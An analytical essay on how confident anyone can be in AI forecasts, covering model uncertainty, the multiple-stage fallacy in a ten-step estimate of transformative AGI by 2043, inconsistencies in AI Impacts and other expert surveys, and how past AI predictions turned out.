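No contest between people and AI systems can test the claim that only processors limit AI, so anyone confident about it is relying on an argument. Arguments can be wrong, which limits how confident anyone can reasonably be.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in safety reports on particle accelerators. Suppose a report calculates that an accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. That is the chance of disaster if the report's reasoning is sound, and the chance of a hidden flaw in the reasoning is probably much larger than one in a billion. For any event X, the overall probability is

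P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is not) × P(not sound)

If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The formula also pulls down very high probabilities. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance that AI will far surpass people. The argument has a 70% chance of being sound, and if it fails, the conclusion still has a 30% chance of being true. Then

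0.99 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.783

so the argument supports a credence of about 78%. Tightening the reasoning from 99% to 100% would only raise this to 79%. To reach 95%, a person would have to be about 94% sure that the argument is sound.

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in an argument's background theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. In AI forecasting, I. J. Good's forecast for 1993 had a flawed model, and a calculation error made the scaling-law interval fifty times too narrow.

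A second argument helps if it can succeed where the first one fails. If two arguments each have a 70% chance of being sound, and their flaws are independent, there is only a 9% chance that both fail. With a credence of 0.99 if at least one argument is sound and 0.30 if neither is, the overall credence rises to 0.99 × 0.91 + 0.30 × 0.09, or about 93%. But arguments about AI's ceiling often share premises. The comparisons of size, speed and energy between brains and computers all assume that somebody will find the right program, so adding one comparison to another raises the credence much less than this calculation suggests.

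### What each version needs

The weak version of the argument, that biology sets no barrier at the human level, needs two premises. The first, that machines are free of the brain's constraints, is close to certain. The second is that nothing else stops them at that level across most cognitive work. Machines already play chess better than people, so the second premise holds for that task, and it would be a strange coincidence if some unrelated limit fell exactly at the human level in most others.

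Besides both of those, the middle version needs ability to keep rising with compute until it is far past the human level, and it needs developers to find enough data and feedback to use that compute. Scaling laws are only indirect evidence that ability will keep rising, because they describe prediction error rather than ability.

The strong version needs a separate premise for every other possible limit. Suppose there are five: missing methods, scarce data, slow experiments, unpredictable events and problems with no usable structure. If each has an 80% chance of never mattering, and they are independent, the chance that none of them matters is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Dependence between them could raise this, but never above 80%, because several claims can't all be true with a higher probability than the least likely one. And 80% is far too high for experiments. Someone who thinks there is a 2%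 chance that no question will ever have to wait for an experiment can't give the strong version more than 2%.

The credences in this table are illustrations of the method. Nobody has measured them.

| Version | Chance the argument is sound | Chance the claim is true if it is | Chance the claim is true if it isn't | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| Middle | 60% | 95% | 40% | 73% |
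| Strong | 2% | 100% | 0% | 2% |

The strong version gets a zero because its premises are the parts of the claim itself. If one of them is false, some other limit applies and the claim is false too. The weak version can still be true when an argument for it is bad.

Readers could reasonably choose other figures for the middle version. If the argument has a 40% chance of being sound, the credence falls to 62%, and if it has an 80% chance, the credence rises to 84%. The strong version would be likely only with very different figures. People who say that only processors limit AI may mean that processors will matter more than anything else, a different claim that deserves a higher credence.

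### Ten steps to less than 1%

Multiplying the premises' probabilities is fair for the strong version because all its premises have to hold. The same method can make a forecast far too low when some steps are optional, or when success at one step makes success at the others more likely.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an essay contest on the future of AI, estimates the probability of each step toward transformative AGI, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. It defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less.

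| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
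| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at less than 1%. That is a forecast about a date, and they don't think AI has a low ceiling, since they gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. They also set a much higher bar than AI that matches people across most cognitive work, which would need no robots and could be expensive. Their 2043 estimate doesn't apply to AGI in that weaker sense.

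### The multiple-stage fallacy

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the standard objection to this kind of estimate, using an example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

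Silver's clearest mistake was in his estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has already survived four stages is probably stronger than Silver thought at the start, so the candidate's chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%.

The effect can be enormous. Suppose a project has ten steps and is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each step succeeds 90% of the time if the project is easy and 30% if it is hard. Seen from the start, every step has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The true chance of finishing is

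0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%

which is almost 30 times as high. After one success the chance of the next is already 75%, and after two it is 84%, because each success is evidence that the project is easy. A forecaster who wrote down 60% for all ten steps would have made the mistake without any single number looking unreasonable.

Arbital adds that people often overlook alternative routes and avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If ten steps each deserve 99%, the product is about 90%, but someone who cautiously assigns 90% to each gets about 35%. Optimists can do the reverse by listing ten routes to AGI, giving each a modest 10%, and treating them as independent, which yields about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

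jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method, which he had used to estimate the chance that a frozen body could one day be revived. He agrees that the later probabilities have to assume earlier success and that this is hard to imagine properly. But he points out that critics had cited only two supposed failures, one of them his own estimate, and that businesses routinely multiply stages to predict how many people who see an offer will end up buying. That's a fair defence of the arithmetic. Businesses, though, can measure each stage on thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for the steps to AGI.

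Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They wrote that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that theirs was fair anyway. They kept the steps generic to avoid ruling out particular routes. They also adjusted the odds of each step for success in earlier ones. For example, they assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, and would face a higher risk of war and regulation. They invited readers to insert their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%.

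Their defence handles conditional probabilities well but is weaker on alternative routes. Better algorithms need fewer chips, so a large success at one step can make up for failure at another, but multiplying the probabilities of separate steps leaves this out. The list also includes five events that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up, such as a race between governments or an expensive early AGI that helps to design cheaper ones. The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to about 1%, so in 99% of cases at least one step has failed before any war or pandemic is counted. Even a 5% chance of a surprise big enough to make up for those failures would raise the total from 0.4% to over 5%. One of the two authors later accepted that adding such surprises was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

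### The ten steps in 2026

By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's results on puzzle games and bots' results against professional forecasters made the algorithms step look more than 60% likely. These results are weaker evidence about learning speed. A computer game gives immediate feedback, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were worried about jobs where feedback is slow and mistakes have serious consequences, such as driving or teaching children to swim.

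The 16% for running costs is the lowest number in the list, and it depends heavily on their estimate that a brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 10,000 times Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶. Running 10²⁰ operations a second would take 100,000 graphics processors, each doing 10¹⁵ on 600 watts, and $6,000 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Kurzweil's figure would take ten processors and 60 cents an hour. Their 16% allows for cheaper chips and for AI that needs much less calculation than a brain. But programs already match or beat people at many tasks on far less than 10²⁰ operations a second, which suggests that their starting point was too high.

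Uncertainty about the brain estimate also affects the step on chips and power. Ignoring the power for cooling, the 946 megawatts of the largest data centre could run about 16 workers at 10²⁰ operations a second each, or about 158,000 at 10¹⁶. If the brain estimate is too high, both steps become easier. But if running costs didn't fall below $25 an hour until 2041, the two years left would be very little time to build the factories.

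Puzzle games and forecasting contests are not evidence about robots, so they give little reason to change that 60%. About 17 of the 20 years in which the five derailments could happen were still left. If the risks were spread evenly over the 20 years, the chance of avoiding all five had risen from 38% to about 44%.

Someone might now put the first five steps at 85%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 65%, though these revisions are also only illustrations. With 44% for avoiding the derailments, the product is about 4%, roughly eleven times the original. The prediction that readers would struggle to get above 10% holds up well, but it's hard to tell how much of that is due to the difficulty of transformative AGI and how much to multiplying so many factors.

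The formula for model uncertainty gives a simpler reason to doubt "less than 1%". Suppose the ten-step framework has an 80% chance of being sound, and the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is 20% if the framework is unsound. Then the overall probability is 0.004 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 4.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the framework is wrong. To stay below 1%, a person would have to be at least 97% sure of the framework, a level of confidence that very few arguments about the next twenty years of technology deserve.

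### Whether to give a number at all

Several of the probabilities above are guesses, and some critics think such guesses do more harm than good. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this about estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or with a theory. Insurers have records of similar drivers, and astronomers can combine counts of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the rate of large ones. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past cases and no reliable theory. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but only for present technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasts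 of AI extinction risk are "feelings dressed up as numbers", and the forecasts they cite differ by a factor of 100 or more.

A forecaster's good record can't justify the estimates either, at least for rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Showing from their scores that the other is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. This is a problem for the 0.4% estimate as well. Sanders had won prizes in forecasting competitions, but no realistic record could show that he can tell 0.4% from 1%.

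They also observe that a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong. This applies to the formula of Ord and colleagues, where the chance that an argument is sound has to be estimated separately. Ord and colleagues accept that such estimates are crude, and look for rough bounds in the record of past mistakes. Drawing on one statistical model, they estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Leaving out the chance that an argument is sound is still a guess, because it amounts to assuming that the argument is certainly sound.

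Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers nobody can explain, but they think forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, can be useful. Forecasts of AGI by a given date fall somewhere in between. Most forecasters don't treat AGI as a tail risk, and earlier milestones provide some evidence, but the lack of close precedents is just as serious.

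The best reply is that people still have to make a decision, even without a reliable probability estimate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch in 1986 without data from large statistical trials. NASA still had to choose whether to launch or wait. The paper argues that people have to work with rough, contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself one of the options.

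A city might be able to spend $1 million now on preparations that would save it $20 million if AGI arrived by 2035. On average, the spending pays off if the probability of AGI by then is above 5%. A mayor who doesn't spend the money and refuses to give a number is acting as though the probability were below 5%, but without stating an estimate that other people could argue with.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible, but choosing such policies still requires judging which risks belong in the range. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is also a claim about probabilities.

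### When a range is better than a point

The mayor may not need a precise number. The city should spend the money if the plausible range is 10% to 60%, but not if it's 0.1% to 2%. A range of 1% to 20% crosses the 5% threshold, which a point estimate of 8% would have hidden. In that case, the city has a reason to look for cheaper preparations or wait for better evidence.

Ranges also show how much a forecaster expects to learn. Suppose two people each give AGI a 30% chance by 2035. One expects no important news for years. The other thinks a new training method has an even chance of working, and that the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% if it works and zero if it doesn't. Their 30% forecasts would get the same score in 2035, but if a test of the method is due next year, the second person has a much better reason to postpone an expensive decision.

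Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, prefers to show the whole spread for a similar reason. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, but the inputs are uncertain by factors of more than ten, and he thinks a single average is misleading. Ranges are harder to evaluate, however, because a wide enough range is never wrong, and neither the Brier nor the logarithmic score can be applied to a forecast like "somewhere between 1% and 20%".

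The 78% in the worked example becomes a range of 55% to 94% if the chance that the argument is sound could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the conclusion is true even if the argument is unsound could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. Uncertainty about soundness alone creates a spread of 28 points, compared with only 12 for uncertainty about the second chance. Checking the argument's premises is therefore the best way to start narrowing the range.

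## Signs of overconfidence before a forecast comes due

A 90% range for when AGI will arrive might be much too narrow, but nobody can check it against the outcome until AGI arrives or the range ends. Some mistakes show up sooner. Forecasts can conflict so badly that many must be wrong whatever happens. A forecast can also depend on the wording of the question, or keep moving in a direction the forecaster could have predicted.

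### Ranges that cannot all be right

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complained that people with confident opinions about AI usually state them too vaguely for anyone to refute. For example, they say that AI can never reason, but not that it will never beat a person at Go. He gave his readers about 30 precise questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half asked for the probability of an event, and half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

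One question asked readers what share of the other participants in programming contests the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. Anyone with no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but most readers gave narrow ranges. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that at most half of them can be right, whatever the result.

Counting how many forecasters' ranges overlap can reveal overconfidence before the result is known. Suppose five people each give a range that they are 90% sure will contain the result, and their ranges are 10–40%, 30–60%, 50–80%, 70–90% and 85–99%. No result lies in more than two of these ranges, so at least three of the five people will be wrong.

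One question like this doesn't prove much, because well-calibrated people who know different things will sometimes disagree badly. But it can't happen often. Suppose that at most half the ranges can be right on a fraction f of the questions. Even if everyone is right on all the others, the share of correct ranges can't exceed

0.5 × f + 1 × (1 − f) = 1 − f/2

and this drops below 90% once f is more than a fifth. Carlini says the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions. If the ranges were as scattered on even a quarter of them as on the programming question, the group was overconfident, and nothing that happens by 2030 can change that.

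A similar check works for yes-or-no questions. If half of a group gives AGI by 2035 a 95% chance and the other half gives it 5%, one half will get a Brier score of 0.0025 and the other 0.9025. The group's average will be about 0.45 whichever half is right, but it would be 0.25 if everyone said 50%.

Neither check identifies who is overconfident. Some of the disagreement might have arisen because Carlini's readers had different programming contests in mind. They may also have given narrow ranges because a range of 0–100% seems like a useless answer and they faced no penalty for being wrong.

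Carlini worries that almost everyone is overconfident about AI, from those who expect it to take all the jobs to those who think it's a fad. His survey can't establish that, because readers chose to take part and could skip any question, and people with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to answer. The argument from overlaps still holds for the readers who did answer.

Some forecasts of advanced AI pass the check easily. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives results from a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The superforecasters' 90% range for the date of advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, and the range for nine AI specialists ran from 2029 to 2100. Any date from 2035 to 2100 lies in both. (These ranges summarize groups, so some individuals may have given much narrower ones.)

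### One question in two wordings

The survey of AI researchers with a 69-year gap between two of its medians came from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covers 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which means that every occupation has become fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, reports these combined forecasts:

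| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation is fully automatable | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so for any year

P(every occupation) ≥ P(every task)

The chance for occupations should therefore be at least 50% by 2047, but the researchers' forecast doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

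A similar problem appears in forecasts about a single job. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports a median estimate of a 10% chance that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2043. Yet the other forecast gives machines a 50% chance of being better at everything, including AI research, by 2047.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that different participants answered the two main questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Chance is still a poor explanation, since the groups were large and earlier surveys had produced the same pattern. The pattern appeared again in the December 2024 survey, for which the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives medians of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, a gap of 56 years.

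A more innocent explanation is that respondents may have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, which could take decades longer than building the machines. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the project tried to prevent this in the question about tasks by telling participants to "think feasibility, not adoption". The question about occupations was also about what machines could do. But Sarma and colleagues, who study these forecasts, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, so busy respondents could have read it that way too.

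80,000 Hours suggests that respondents might imagine people still doing a few jobs, such as priest, after machines have become better at every task. The survey's instructions were to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, but respondents may not have done so. They might also think of short exercises, like translating a page, when asked about "every task", but of the hardest job they can think of when asked about "every occupation".

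80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that respondents weren't thinking carefully. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, leans towards this explanation. He asks what respondents think the world will look like during the two generations when machines do AI research better and more cheaply than people but can't yet do every job. He points out that the researchers who ran the survey found the gap confusing.

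The innocent explanations are a better defense of the respondents than of people who quote the results. If researchers understood the two questions differently, "AI researchers expect AGI in 2047" is true of only one wording, and anyone who builds a narrow range around 2047 is ignoring the answers to the other.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question while keeping the definition the same. It gave some participants a probability and asked for a year ("When will the chance reach 50%?"). It gave others a number of years and asked for a probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?").

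A forecaster who says the chance of AGI reaches 50% in 2047 should also say 50% when asked for the chance by 2047. But Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

This difference is much smaller than the 69-year gap, but in some ways it is worse, because it can't be explained by the difference in meaning between a task and an occupation. It suggests that many respondents have no settled forecast and produce one when asked. If so, a range of five years either side of the survey's median would be too narrow even as a description of what researchers believe.

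People can test themselves for overconfidence by answering the same question in two wordings. Suppose someone gives a 90% range of 2035 to 2060 under one wording and, a month later, 2070 to 2130 under another that they agree means the same thing. The ranges don't overlap, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and at least one range should have a probability of 50% or less.

Superforecasters' answers vary with the question too. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a median of 2060 for advanced AI. But when asked whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, they put the chance at 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2077. The answers don't contradict each other, because Bostrom might have stricter standards than the other question, but the choice of question can shift the superforecasters' date by about 17 years.

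### When 23% was not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with LEAP, its panel of AI experts. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say each scenario best matched reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

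The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ a lot. Two experts could both answer 23% while holding very different beliefs. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and so think there is no chance that a majority will. The other might think there is a 46% chance that about half the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will.

The phrase "best matched" is also a problem. The rapid scenario included AI that outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer, but a panelist could reasonably call it the closest of the three even if no cures had appeared.

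The institute corrected the report after criticism in which titotal played an important part. According to the new wording, quoted in a comment on the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The experts may have answered well, but it was overconfident to treat their answers as probabilities of something they hadn't forecast.

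### Revisions that a forecaster could have predicted

People should change their forecasts when they learn something, so a revision is not in itself a bad sign. But they shouldn't be able to predict which way their credence will move on average. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and is waiting for the results of a new training method. There is a 25% chance that the results will be good, which would raise the credence to 50%, and a 75% chance that they will be bad, which would lower it to 10%. The average is

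0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20

which is the credence they have today. If the average had come to 30%, they would already have had a reason to say 30%. Today's credence should always equal the expected value of tomorrow's.

A single large revision is therefore compatible with good forecasting, but large revisions shouldn't happen too often. If well-calibrated forecasters start at 10%, they should later reach 50% in at most one case in five. Once they reach 50%, the event happens about half the time, so if they reached it in more than one case in five, the event would happen more than 10% of the time.

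A long series of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious, because after a while the forecaster should expect the next one. But a forecast date can keep moving later without the forecaster having made a mistake. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year has a median about 13.5 years away. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still about 13.5 years away, so the date has moved one year later, and it will keep moving for as long as AGI fails to arrive. These small moves balance the small chance of a very large one, when AGI arrives and the forecaster's credence jumps to 100%.

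Forecasters whose dates keep getting earlier don't have this excuse. Each year without AGI is a reason to move the forecast later, so moving it earlier requires evidence of faster progress strong enough to outweigh that.

### The AI Impacts surveys since 2016

AI Impacts has asked about both milestones four times, so its surveys are the obvious place to look for drift. The table takes its sample sizes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and its dates for every task from Portfolio. The occupation dates come from Portfolio, Sarma and colleagues, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which the median answer was 100 years.

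| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2116 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(Published figures for 2022 differ by a year, so some sources give 2060 and call the next change 13 years.)

The forecast date for every task moved earlier all three times. This is weak evidence of drift, because if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The first move was also small, only two years over a six-year period.

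The drop of 12 or 13 years between 2022 and 2023 looks more like a reaction to a surprise. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those surveys, and 80,000 Hours concludes that the researchers were as surprised as everyone else. The drop still suggests that many of them had been too sure in 2022 that such systems were far off. The further drop of five years in 2024 is harder to judge. Researchers might have learned something new from that year's models, or they might have reacted too little in 2023. If forecasts in the next few surveys also move earlier, the second explanation will be much more plausible.

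The occupation dates don't drift steadily. They moved 48 years later, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. Part of the first change may come from the method, because the 2016 figure is the median of individual answers, while the later ones come from forecasts that AI Impacts combined into a single curve. Even so, this column alone gives more reason to worry that the researchers lacked stable opinions than that their forecasts drifted steadily.

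The surveys also questioned different people. AI Impacts notes that the 2022 survey drew on two venues and the 2023 survey on six. In 2024 the project sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, with a response rate of 10%, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The rule about revisions applies to one person's credence, or to a group whose members stay the same. A survey's median can change because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind.

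### The Metaculus dates

According to 80,000 Hours, the median date for AGI on Metaculus was about 50 years away in 2020. By early 2025 it was about 2031, roughly four decades earlier. The change was much larger than in the AI Impacts surveys. The Metaculus question has four conditions, including robotic abilities, so its dates aren't directly comparable with forecasts of when AI will be able to do every task or every occupation.

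The size of the fall suggests that forecasters in 2020 gave too little probability to early dates. Several big surprises in a row could also produce such a fall, and the period included ChatGPT and GPT-4. But forecasters who kept seeing AI do better than they expected should at some point have started to expect it, and moved their dates much earlier in one step. The fall is weaker evidence about any one forecaster, because the people answering also changed, and 80,000 Hours thinks the site attracts people unusually interested in AI.

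In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, so someone who had extrapolated the earlier trend toward sooner dates would have got the direction wrong. But the reversal was small, and half of it could come from another year passing without AGI.

### Too much movement

Forecasts can also swing back and forth too much without drifting in either direction. For a credence p, the quantity p(1 − p) measures the remaining uncertainty, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's, the average squared revision equals the average fall in p(1 − p).

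In the example of the new training method, the credence either rises by 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 or falls by 0.1. The average squared revision is 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 before the results and averages 0.13 afterwards, so it also falls by 0.03.

This limits how much a forecast should move before the question is settled. If a forecast starts at 20%, its squared revisions should add up to 0.16 on average. For a forecaster who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and up to 60% again, they already total 0.48, three times as much. That could be bad luck on one question, but the same pattern across many questions would mean the forecaster was treating weak evidence as strong.

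Returning to an earlier view once is not unusual. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his expected date later and then concluded that the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027 "after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Judging whether he overreacted either time would require the probabilities he gave at each stage as well as the dates.

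## How past forecasts about AI turned out

People have been forecasting dates for advances in AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a database of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

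The paper's finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Had the finding been sound, there would have been no reason to prefer an AI researcher's date for AGI to a journalist's.

### A column that meant something else

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported comparing 62 expert predictions with 33 non-expert ones. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a prediction, and one of them, "expert authority", applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33. That column seems to have covered both experts who consulted their intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on experts.

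An AI researcher who argued from hardware trends could count as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good were each counted in both the expert and non-expert groups, but such duplicates made up only a little over a tenth of the data.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting AI in more than 75 years |
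|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups look quite different in the corrected data, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference doesn't show that any group is more accurate, so it doesn't establish whether expertise improves forecasts.

In April 2026, a decade after the correction, Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". They used it to support their point that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, which is true even without that finding.

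In a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala lists three of the paper's other findings that still hold: the predictions disagree widely, many past ones were wrong, and psychologists have found that people rarely develop expertise without good feedback. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) calculate that the predicted dates have a standard deviation of 26 years, even after leaving out those beyond 2100.

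The original paper also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The data don't support the joke that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The joke that AI is always about 20 years away has more support, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. That count doesn't depend on the faulty column, but Armstrong's new table suggests that the habit is stronger among AGI researchers and futurists than among other AI researchers.

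The comparison with failed predictions is weaker. The paper found that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like the rest, but it compared them using the same faulty groups. The failures were also bound to be mostly short-range, since a prediction made in 1970 for the year 2050 couldn't have failed by 2012.

### The milestones of the 2016 survey

AI Impacts asked AI researchers about much more than AGI in its surveys. The 2016 survey included 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander compared the researchers' median predicted dates with what AI had done by 2023. By then, 17 of the milestones had either happened or reached their predicted date.

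| Result by 2023 | Milestones | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI got there four or five years early | 6 | Writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech in many accents |
| AI got there within a year of the median date | 5 | Writing a history essay, winning at poker |
| The date came, but AI wasn't there yet | 6 | Folding laundry, phone banking, the video game Angry Birds |

As many milestones came earlier than forecast as later, which is impressive, but this result depends on some difficult judgments. When Alexander graded a later survey with the same milestones, he marked speech transcription and one other "early" milestone as not yet achieved. Without those two, the researchers would look slightly too optimistic.

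The forecasts in the later survey, from summer 2022, were far less accurate. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the new panel's median dates. It reached eight of them before the year by which the panel had given them a 10% chance. Three had been reached before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the panel's median forecast for this milestone was 2027.

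ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and achieved five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents may have assumed that a question about something AI could already do must mean something harder, but that can't explain their forecasts for these five.

Alexander suggests that researchers were so accurate in 2016 and so inaccurate in 2022 because many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. If "hard but not impossible" always means six years, they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI succeeds in 2023, the first answer is off by one year and the second by five, though both came from the same habit. Between the two surveys, the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between keeping a fixed date and always naming the same number of years.

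If this explanation is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky. The 2022 panel also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between its predicted order and the actual one.

The 2023 grading also left out errors that may be the largest. The 2016 panel thought AI would match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2051. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad is for school students, so the two achievements aren't equivalent, but the result suggests that 2051 is decades too late.

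### The 2022 tournament

People who specialize in forecasting might do better than AI researchers. Alexander cites an analysis that compared Metaculus's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on past frequencies. The forecasts beat the formula both overall and on the 56 questions about AI, but the margin on the AI questions was only about 70% as large. Either AI is harder to forecast or Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

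In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting the same questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. They made their last forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

The tournament's question about whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists covered 2030 and later dates. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance for 2030 and the median expert gave 3%. The AI specialists gave 9%, but only five of them answered.

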